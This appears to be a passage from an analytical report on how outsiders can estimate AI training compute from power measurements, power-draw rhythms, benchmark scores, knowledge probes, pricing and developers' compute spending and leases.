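Newkirk and colleagues measured the power servers drew during training instead of relying on rated power. Nvidia rates servers of this kind, with eight H100s each, at 10.2 kW. Some of the data came from a single server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, recorded every five minutes. The rest came from a public benchmark submission by the company Sustainable Metal Cloud, with readings about every two seconds from as many as 64 servers. The 116,646 readings came from nine training jobs, which included versions of the language models Llama and GPT-3 and the image classifier ResNet.

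Even the most demanding jobs averaged no more than about 76% of the rated power. An idle server drew 1.8 kW, and a stress test that ran all its processors flat out drew 8.4 kW. For language models, the fitted relation is

average server power = 1.86 + 6.89 × log x / (5.11 + log x) kilowatts

where x is the number of operations each server performs in one training step. The curve is almost flat in the range that matters. With base-10 logarithms, which reproduce the study's worked example, a thousandfold increase in x from 10^15 to 10^18 raises the estimate only from 7.0 to 7.2 kW. Since x measures the size of a step rather than the speed of the work, the model does not supply utilization either. An analyst still has to take that from somewhere else.

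The model's energy estimates were off by about 11% on average for the jobs used to fit it, and by 5.4% for four others. Multiplying the running time by the server's rated power gave an error of 37%, and using the rated power of the chips alone gave an error of 27%. Models usually do worse on new cases than on the ones used to fit them. Newkirk and colleagues suggest that this one did better because the new jobs kept the chips busier, but four jobs are also too few to establish an error rate.

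The fit left out one Brookhaven job in which the chips were busy only 36% of the time, probably because they were waiting for data from memory. Leaving it out is reasonable for a model of well-run training, but it means the quoted errors don't cover badly run training. The largest job in the data used 512 chips for just under an hour, whereas frontier runs use tens of thousands of chips for months.

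Newkirk and colleagues consider a cluster of 20,000 H100s that trains for 90 days. Using their model, they estimate that each server draws 7.3 kW and the cluster uses 49.0 GWh in total, including cooling and power losses. The estimate based on rated power is 68 GWh. The lower total corresponds to an average of 1.13 kW per chip, less than the 1.3 kW assumed above.

At 40% utilization, 1.13 kW per chip would raise the ratio to about 1.26 × 10^24 FLOP per GWh. At the 35% that Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 achieved, the ratio falls back to 1.1 × 10^24. The round figure seems about right for a well-run H100 cluster, but only because its errors in power and utilization, each roughly 15%, cancel out. If the chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B drew 1.13 kW each, a meter would have shown about 35 GWh, and the ratio would have led to an estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the count from the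 model.

Idle servers still use power, so idle time raises the energy used per operation. A server that trains half the time and is idle the other half performs half as many operations as one that trains continuously, but uses about 62% as much energy. An analyst who applied the ratio of operations to energy from continuous training would overestimate the server's compute by about 25%.

### Newer chips and other number formats

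The ratio also changes with the hardware. The table shows the H100 figure scaled by Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity per megawatt, assuming that utilization and cooling overheads stay the same.

| Chips | H100-equivalents per MW of IT power | Approximate FLOP per GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 560 | 0.9 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia H100 | 690 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1,210 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

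An analyst who used the H100 ratio for a GB200 site would get a figure 43% too low, which is a larger error than any in the power model. A meter reading removes the uncertainty about how many chips are running, but it does not show which type they are.

The effect of number formats is harder to predict. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured it on one Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor (*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, 2026). They ran large matrix multiplications in 60 combinations of number format, memory placement and input values, and recorded how much energy the chip's board used. Energy use ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The format alone changed it by a factor of 13.5. The input values changed it by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Memory placement changed it by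 only 4%, though it would probably matter more for work that moves a lot of data.

The factor of 13.5 overstates the problem for training because its upper end comes from 32-bit arithmetic, which the A100 performs at a sixteenth of its 16-bit speed and which developers avoid for most of the work. In the 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Switching to 8-bit integers doubles the chip's peak speed, but it lowered the energy per operation by only 29% for the operations that use the least energy, so 8-bit training may save much less energy than the rise in speed suggests.

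The ratio of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP per GWh corresponds to 3.3 picojoules per operation. This is more than the older A100 needed for 16-bit arithmetic, because it includes the energy used by the server, by cooling and by chips while they are idle during real training.

### What total energy can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues used these measurements to work out how tightly an energy reading limits the amount of computation. The energy a machine uses over a period is

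E = r × C + E0

where C is the number of operations, r is their average energy cost and E0 is the energy used for everything else. A meter gives only E. If r could lie anywhere within a factor of two, then C is uncertain by about the same factor, and uncertainty about E0 adds to that.

In this scenario, an inspector knows that a machine did a certain amount of declared work and uses the energy reading to estimate how much other work it could also have done. In the worst case, the reading was consistent with other work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because other formats run faster.

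That is an upper bound, because it combines the least favorable value of every unknown, and a single machine may not be able to reach all of them at once. The researchers constructed a schedule that reached 0.41, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and that bound. If the inspector can also rerun the declared work under observed conditions, the bound falls to as low as 0.059.

A chip's voltage and clock speed also affect the energy per operation, by an estimated factor of 1.5, but the researchers could not control either. They also took their readings from the chip's own sensor instead of an external meter. The bound could differ on other hardware.

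For an ordinary training run, 1.16 is far too pessimistic, because the developer has good reason to use its chips efficiently and in a familiar format. The figure matters more to an analyst who wants a ceiling that holds regardless of what the chips were doing. A GB200 system at full 8-bit speed performs about 8.6 × 10^24 operations per GWh of IT energy, so a ceiling based on it would be about eight times the H100 estimate for the same reading.

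### The rhythm of training

Second-to-second changes in power might show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, which an energy total can't. In synchronous training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step. Power drops by around 30% while they communicate, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference usually has no such synchronized cycle because customers' requests arrive at irregular times.

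Measurements on real servers show part of this pattern. Newkirk and colleagues plotted the power of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and it dropped on all eight at once when the servers synchronized. With ResNet, power stayed almost flat. Readings every two seconds are too slow to resolve a one-second cycle, so the drops in the Llama run must include longer pauses. Newkirk and colleagues estimate from their data that the power of an 80,000-chip cluster could swing by about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds.

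The other October 2026 study by Kimpson and colleagues tests whether a meter for a whole facility could detect the one-second cycle. Their method cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second (Hz) that persists from frame to frame. The search allows this frequency to drift, because overheated chips or congested links can slow a whole run. The method reports training if the result stands out more than in 99% of simulated traces where inference replaces the main training run.

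In 200 simulated traces at each level of drift, the method detected every training run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz and 96% of runs with the largest drift, 1.5 Hz. A simpler search for a fixed frequency found 98% of the steady runs but only 23% of those that drifted by 0.4 Hz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would need about 3.4 readings a second. Utility meters typically record energy every 15 minutes or every hour, which is enough to calculate total energy use but too slow for this method. The method would therefore need a dedicated meter, and installing one normally requires the operator's consent or a legal power to require it.

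At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, a site without a large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, because each day has 288 windows. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows into a single decision, and that version raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

All these rates come from simulated data. The model of training power uses published measurements, but its developers could not test it quantitatively against a real facility because operators keep such data private. The model of inference has less support because Kimpson and colleagues devised it themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. One training run accounts for 90% of the simulated AI load, so the results don't show how well the method would find a small run in a busy data center.

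Real measurements exist mainly for single chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a fast current probe, clamped around a chip's power cables, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. A facility meter is much slower and records the combined power of many chips. A single chip is also a poor model for the one-second cycle, because it has no other chips to wait for. On one A100, the cycle changed power draw by only about 0.4%.

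A detection shows that the power has a regular cycle, which something other than training could cause. The A100's own power management produced a cycle at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz, inside the search range, and inference on large batches of stored requests could produce one too. An inspector could keep a list of known cycles for each facility, but compiling it would require access to the hardware.

Total energy use and patterns in power use over time are both weaker evidence when an operator disguises its activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying chip activity from power use is likely to be difficult when the operator is a well-resourced state.

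The rhythm of a site's energy use could show which weeks it spent training, so that an analyst counts only the energy used in those weeks. To estimate the size of the run, the analyst would still have to convert that energy into operations, which requires knowing the type of chip and assuming a utilization.

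## Benchmark scores and other traces of a released model

Anyone who can query a released model can test it without knowing where its developer trained it or on which chips. Its test scores, knowledge of obscure facts, price and speed all depend partly on training compute. These proxies describe a single model, so an analyst doesn't have to separate its training run from the data center's other work. But they also depend on other factors, including training methods, which change quickly.

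### From a score to an estimate of compute

Larger training runs tend to produce models with higher scores. Over the middle range of a test, the relation is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

S = a + b × log C

where S is the score in percentage points, C is training compute and b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. An analyst fits a and b to models with known compute, then solves for C when a developer discloses none:

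C = 10^((S − a)/b)

Epoch AI fitted lines relating score to training compute for two tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, they rise by about 17 points, but the models scatter much more widely around the line.

Because the slope is shallow, small differences in score produce large differences in estimated compute. If a model scores 8 points above the GPQA line, the estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(8/12), or about 4.6. Epoch AI lists a standard deviation of about 3 points for Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy, which alone corresponds to a factor of 1.8.

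The table shows the results from a line with Epoch AI's slope that passes through Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 51% and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | GPQA Diamond score | Compute from the line (FLOP) | Compute from other evidence (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 33% | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 42% | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 42% | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
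| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2.6 × 10^25 | undisclosed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 56% | 9.9 × 10^25 | undisclosed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 58% | 1.5 × 10^26 | undisclosed |

Nemotron-4 and DeepSeek-V2 have the same score, although Nvidia used about 18 times as much compute to train Nemotron-4. The compute figure for GPT-4 comes from secondhand reports, but if that figure is right, the line underestimates GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 17. Drawing the line through GPT-4 instead would raise every estimate by the same factor and put GPT-4o at 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The choice of reference models can therefore affect the estimates much more than the precision of the test does.

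Two benchmarks can also give different estimates of relative compute for the same pair of models. GPT-4o mini matches the first version of GPT-4o on MATH Level 5, at 48%, which suggests equal compute, but it scores 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which suggests 5.6 times less compute.

### Epoch AI's eleven imputed models

Epoch AI compared how fast training compute was growing inside and outside China, using a snapshot of its data from 7 January 2025. The snapshot had no compute figures for some of the most important models, so Epoch AI estimated the compute of 11 of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from their benchmark scores.

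Epoch AI considered these estimates more speculative than most of its others and kept them out of its published dataset. It found that adding them did not noticeably change the results of the comparison, which is reassuring about the trend but is little evidence about any one model. The trend lines are based on 109 models released since 2018, and frontier compute outside China grew about 4.8-fold a year. Over seven years, that growth multiplies compute by nearly 60,000, so a fivefold error in the estimates for a few recent models barely changes the slope.

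A regulator asking whether GPT-4o exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would lack that protection. The estimate in the table is 2.6 times the threshold, and a 5-point error on GPQA Diamond would account for the difference.

### Where scores stop responding to compute

Random guessing earns about 25% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggle to do better. Llama 2 70B scored 25% with 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The Chinese model Yi-1.5-34B scored only 6% with 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, probably because it often failed to give its answers in the required format, which is how Epoch AI explains other scores below chance. The line relating scores to training compute would give an estimate of 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP for Yi-1.5-34B, more than 100 times too low.

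A score near chance is a censored observation. It suggests that compute was below some ceiling, but not how far below. The ceiling holds only for models trained with similar methods, since DeepSeek-V2 reached 42% with about 10^24 FLOP. With an easier test, it would be easier to distinguish between small models, but strong models would soon get nearly everything right.

Scores flatten out near the top of a test, so an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, describes them better than a straight line. The curve is steepest at 50%, and its slope at a score p is proportional to p × (1 − p). If a test gains 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 50%, it gains only about 2.3 points at 95%. A one-point difference, or two of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, then corresponds to a factor of 2.7 in compute at 95%, compared with 1.2 at 50%.

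The straight line fails more obviously here. For a model that scores 90%, it gives 6.8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 15 times what all of Colossus 2 could perform in 90 days at 40% utilization. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach this flat region within months or years of release, so a line fitted to scores from 2024 is of little use for the leading models of 2026.

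Faulty questions further lower the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, so even a perfect model would have scored far below 100%.

### What a combined index repairs

Ho and colleagues put many tests on one scale, so that easy tests separate weak models and hard tests separate strong ones. They model the expected score as

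score = σ(α × (M − D))

where M is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, without using any information about compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different numerical scale. It covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. Epoch AI first rescales the results so that guessing counts as zero and, where it knows a test's error rate, the highest achievable score counts as one.

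This largely solves the floor and ceiling problems, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. Very new tests help less at first. Ho and colleagues think the formula probably overestimates their difficulty because few models do well on them. Combining tests also averages out some quirks of individual models, such as the Claude models' strong results in coding and weak results on a test with images.

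The index is still a measure of capability, and it needs another regression to become an estimate of compute. For that, Ho and colleagues use

M = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the training methods and data. Among Llama models built with the same methods, they found an average k of 0.168. The ten most capable models in their data lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in compute. Even a precise index would therefore leave considerable uncertainty about compute if k were slightly wrong or the developers' methods differed.

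Epoch AI also takes each model's best score across different settings, including how much computation the model uses for each answer, so a high score can reflect computation done after training, while answering questions.

### Why an old line overestimates new models

Developers keep finding better training methods and data, which raise b in the formula above, so a new model can match an older one with less compute. Epoch AI found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 did better on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 than older models trained with the same compute. An analyst who applies a line fitted to older models to such a model will overestimate its compute.

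Ho and colleagues track the most capable models and estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. When they instead track the models with the most efficient training methods, they estimate ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. A lower k means that compute has less effect on capability, so better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The LLaMA 2 family's k of 0.20 implies a fourfold yearly gain from better methods, while the LLaMA 3.1 family's k of 0.12 implies a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 result less because they cannot explain why its k is so low.

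Another estimate, the "Densing Law", concerns model size instead of compute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) summarizes it as capability per parameter doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a developer could match a year-old model with about one-eleventh of its parameters. With the same number of training tokens, compute would fall by the same factor.

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | Estimate from a one-year-old line for a model that took 10^25 FLOP |
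|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 6 (range 1–50) | 6 × 10^25 (10^25 to 5 × 10^26) |
| Most efficient training methods | 9 (range 3–40) | 9 × 10^25 (3 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^26) |
| Most capable models, k from LLaMA 2 | 4 (range 1–10) | 4 × 10^25 (10^25 to 10^26) |
| Most capable models, k from LLaMA 3.1 | 20 (range 7–50) | 2 × 10^26 (7 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26) |
| Densing Law, same number of tokens | 11 | 1.1 × 10^26 |

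Dividing an estimate by six for each year of the reference models' age would remove the average drift. But with year-old references, the corrected figure would be six times too low if the true yearly gain were 1 (no improvement), and eight times too high if it were 50. Using newer reference models is better, because at a sixfold yearly gain, three-month-old references would cause an error of only a factor of about 1.6.

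### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Some practices raise scores in jumps, which a yearly rate cannot account for. One is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Training the smaller model takes little compute, but its scores partly reflect the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates for this reason.

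Between its May and September 2024 versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was distilled from Gemini 1.5 Pro, rose from 41% to 49% on GPQA Diamond and from 23% to 58% on MATH Level 5. On the two lines, these gains correspond to 4.6 and 114 times as much compute, respectively. Google is unlikely to have used 100 times as much compute for an update four months later, so most of the gain on MATH probably came from improvements to the later stages of training.

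Reinforcement learning causes even larger errors. OpenAI used it to train its o1 models to reason at length before answering. The smaller o1-mini scored 81% on MATH Level 5, compared with 45% for Llama 3.1 405B. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, that difference would imply that o1-mini took 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train, ten times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a much later and larger model. Epoch AI leaves o1 out of its trend lines because it has no compute estimate for the model.

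### GPT-5 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the more capable GPT-5 in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 because it focused on post-training. A method that infers compute from capability would therefore probably give GPT-5 the higher estimate, which is the wrong order.

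Ho and colleagues give GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, 2.65. With their average k of 0.168, the difference implies that GPT-5 used exp(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times, as much compute. Correcting for five months of progress at sixfold a year lowers the estimate to about 13 times. Even progress at fiftyfold a year would only lower it to about five times. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5.

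The same correction fails in the opposite direction for GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, puts the model's pre-training compute at ten times that of GPT-4. Ho and colleagues give GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, so the uncorrected formula implies a ratio of about 18, reasonably close to ten. Correcting for two years of progress at sixfold a year lowers the ratio to about one-half.

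Reasoning probably explains the difference. Ho and colleagues note that every model that raised the capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 was not one. Their yearly rate includes gains from reasoning, which GPT-4.5 did not use, and is too low for a model like GPT-5 that used it heavily. Separate lines for the two kinds of model would work better. This approach seems to work for models without reasoning, since tmychow fitted a line to eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and found that GPT-4.5 performed at least as well as the line predicted. There are fewer reasoning models with known compute to fit a line to.

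Extrapolating from earlier GPT models would also have misled outsiders. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier release was roughly 100 times as large as the one before, and that pre-training GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if the trend had continued.

The test is limited because OpenAI has not confirmed the ratio and Epoch AI's view is itself an inference. It also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute used to develop GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

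### Estimating size from what a model knows

Another approach is to estimate the parameter count first and then calculate compute from it. A model has to store obscure facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, whereas it can work out the answer to a mathematics problem. Studies that Li cites put storage capacity at roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can recall many obscure facts must be large.

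Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, removed the ambiguous ones, and used the remaining 1,311. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 2 of the true size. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2.

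The method's main advantage is that the relation between accuracy and model size hardly changes over time. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even a rise of 0.33 points a month, the upper end of the 95% interval, would inflate size estimates by less than a factor of 2 a year.

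Refusals are a bigger problem because some developers train their models to say they don't know when they are unsure, which lowers the score even if the model has stored the answer. Li estimates about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8, and attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, not smaller models. Reasoning before answering can raise the score. It added 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough to multiply the size estimate by 12 with the same parameters.

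*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it predicts texts that nearly every developer's training data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić gives the model fragments of different lengths, records how often it predicts the next word correctly, and combines hundreds of these results into one number. Nikolić then fits the logarithm of model size to that number on 19 dense open models (R² = 0.95).

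Nikolić presents the results as lower bounds, and they held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in a further test. The method assumes that size affects memorization more than anything else does. If training length varied more between models than size did, the single number could reflect training length instead. The method also assumes that developers don't deliberately distort the answers.

### From size to compute

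Scores on knowledge tests track the total parameters of mixture-of-experts models more closely than the active parameters, which are the ones needed to calculate training compute. Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' scores, while active parameters explained 41%. Li estimates that GPT-5 with reasoning has about 2 trillion total parameters, with an interval of 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. If between 5% and 25% of 2 trillion parameters were active and OpenAI used 15 to 30 trillion tokens, pre-training would have taken between 9 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The uncertainty in the parameter count would widen this tenfold range.

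Some studies avoid guessing the number of training tokens by using a regression to estimate directly from model size. For models whose developers disclose little else, Wang and colleagues estimate training emissions as proportional to parameter count to the power of 1.45, so a model with ten times the parameters would have about 28 times the emissions. The exponent is above 1 largely because developers usually train larger models on more tokens.

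When they hid all but the parameter count and a few other details of well-documented models, the median error was 99% of the true emissions, and 90% of the errors were below 192%. When they also kept the training compute, the median error was 57%, and 90% of the errors were below 120%. An error of 120% can mean an estimate 2.2 times the true value, so the factor of about 1.2 in their main text is too favorable.

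Assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter can be much worse. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (Pachot and Petit, 2026) uses 20 tokens per parameter when no better figure is available. That ratio comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 model whose developers looked for the best balance between model size and data for a fixed amount of compute. Developers now often train smaller models on much more data, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta used about 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B, so the default would underestimate that model's compute by a factor of nearly 11.

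An error in the assumed size also counts twice under this default, because doubling the size doubles the assumed tokens as well. Pachot and Petit estimate that training took 102 GWh for GPT-5.2, whose size is undisclosed, and only 0.16 GWh for Llama 3.1 70B. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1 70B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take roughly 7 GWh on H100s. Pachot and Petit describe their results as orders of magnitude for screening, but their Llama estimate seems to be too low by a factor of about 45.

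### Price and speed

A model's price is a rough sign of its size, since larger models cost more to run. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood notes that OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, and he attributes the difference to size. But GPT-4.5 was 15 times as expensive for input and only 10 times as expensive for output, so the two prices suggest different size ratios. Prices also include a profit margin, which a company can change without changing the model.

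Speed has a firmer physical basis, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory to generate each token. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 trillion bytes a second, so a dense model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, could generate at most about 67 tokens a second for one user. A model twice as large could reach the same speed if its developer stored each parameter in half a byte. Serving many customers at once also changes the speed. Li estimates that model sizes inferred from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of 2 or more.

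Price and speed usually depend more on active parameters than knowledge test scores do, so they complement those scores. None of these methods reveals how many tokens the developer trained the model on. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size and cost about the same to run, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on 15 trillion.

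## From a site's capacity to the compute spent on training

To turn a site's capacity into an estimate of training compute, an analyst multiplies the count from the machines by a fifth factor, the training share:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time × training share

The training share is the fraction of the site's chip-hours that went into the run being estimated. Outsiders can learn much about the number of chips and their peak speed from satellite images, permits and chip sales. Utilization, time and the training share depend on how the developer used the hardware, and developers rarely publish these figures.

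### What outsiders know about each factor

Analysts usually estimate the chip count from a site's IT power, but for some developers they start from chip purchases. Purchased chips may sit in a warehouse or a half-finished hall for months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips enter service 1.5 to 6 months after they are sold. Google was buying chips so fast that, under this assumption, only about 69% of the chips it owned at the end of 2025 would have been running (90% interval 55–88%).

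Manufacturers publish peak speeds, so most of the uncertainty about speed comes from not knowing which chips a site contains. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD but does not disclose the proportions. The mix of manufacturers may have a fairly small effect on the estimate. When Epoch AI raised the assumed share of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in Anthropic's 2025 power from 20% to 80%, the estimated capacity fell by only 15%. Mistaking one chip generation for another, such as the H100 for the GB200, causes a larger error.

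The best evidence on utilization is still the 35% implied by the records of Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. Denain and Wu, writing in March 2026, assumed 15–35% for pre-training at MiniMax and Z.ai, partly because H800s exchange data more slowly than H100s. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning may therefore get several times fewer operations from the same chips, but outsiders have little idea how large the reduction is.

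The length of a run is also hard to find out. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 90–165 days, probably between May and September 2024, on 40,000–100,000 H100s. It based the number of chips on a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, using satellite images and another analyst's estimate. Each range is an 80% interval, and on a logarithmic scale the midpoints are about 63,000 chips and 122 days. With 40% utilization and a training share of 1, the chain gives

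63,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 122 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

A training share of 1 means that training GPT-4.5 used all those chips for the whole period. If other work used a third of the chip-hours, the estimate would fall to about 1.8 × 10^26.

### How developers divide their compute

The most detailed breakdown of a frontier developer's compute spending covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, but the research cost had been spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which raises research spending in 2024 to $2 billion and the total to $6.8 billion. Final training runs took about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the total.

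GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of that. At the midpoints above, its training run comes to about 184 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $370 million at $2 per chip-hour.

But 7% is an average for the whole company. Training GPT-4.5 may have used nearly every chip at Goodyear for months, while the training share was zero at a site that only served customers. An analyst who applied the company average to Goodyear could underestimate the run's compute more than tenfold.

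The split between research and inference also changes from year to year. The table shows compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Anthropic figures come from the prospectus it published in October 2026.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Research and training | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about 50% | no estimate |
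| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | at least 51%, with internal use | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66%, with internal use | no estimate |

The share going to research and training fell over time at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic, so an analyst can't safely apply one company's trend to another. The Anthropic percentages are estimates by Tom's Hardware, which subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and an upper estimate of the cost of serving free users. The remainder includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, which may be considerable. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides that pool among training, research and serving.

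These shares, like those given earlier for final runs, are shares of money spent, not of operations performed. Anthropic's compute costs include data center rent, equipment leases and energy bills, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

The newest figures for final runs come from two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, and a different delay would have changed which models they counted. Even without MiniMax's video models, which are hard to estimate, the 90% interval for that company's final runs still spans 6–24% of research spending.

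The company-wide shares are more useful as a check on the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later, which suggests an average of about 0.9 million. If half went to research and a tenth of that to final runs, as in 2024, the final runs used the equivalent of 45,000 H100s for the year. At 40% utilization, that is about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP for all of OpenAI's final runs in 2025. For an estimate of 2 × 10^27 FLOP for one of those runs to be right, OpenAI would have had to divide its compute very differently.

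Newer hardware can also change the division. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research, reports in a November 2026 summary that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year while "agentic inference capacity" grew 4.6-fold. Agentic inference capacity is the amount of text that chips could generate for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It grew faster because newer systems generate more text for the same peak speed.

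Suppose a developer's inference and total compute followed those rates, and that half its compute went to inference at the start. A year later, inference would still take half if the developer served 4.6 times as much text, but only 28% if it served 2.6 times as much, leaving more for training. The actual share depends on demand, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it. Growth in capacity therefore doesn't show how much of that capacity developers use for inference.

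### Tenants, leases and runs spread over several sites

The company that owns a data center is often not the one training models in it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and most of them rent some of it out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it. A Google data center could be used to train both a Gemini model and an Anthropic model while also running either company's models for customers.

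A lease can suddenly change how much of a site's capacity a company can use. Epoch AI assumes that SpaceXAI used all of the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centers until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips starting in October, probably also about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Without Colossus 1 and the chips rented to Google, SpaceX's mid-2026 fleet falls from 1.4 million H100-equivalents to about 840,000, and Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 reduces it further. Attributing the whole fleet to SpaceXAI would therefore overstate its capacity by at least two-thirds.

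Satellite images of the cooling equipment would show none of this. The current tenants also may not stay. According to Tom's Hardware, either side can cancel the Anthropic lease on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027.

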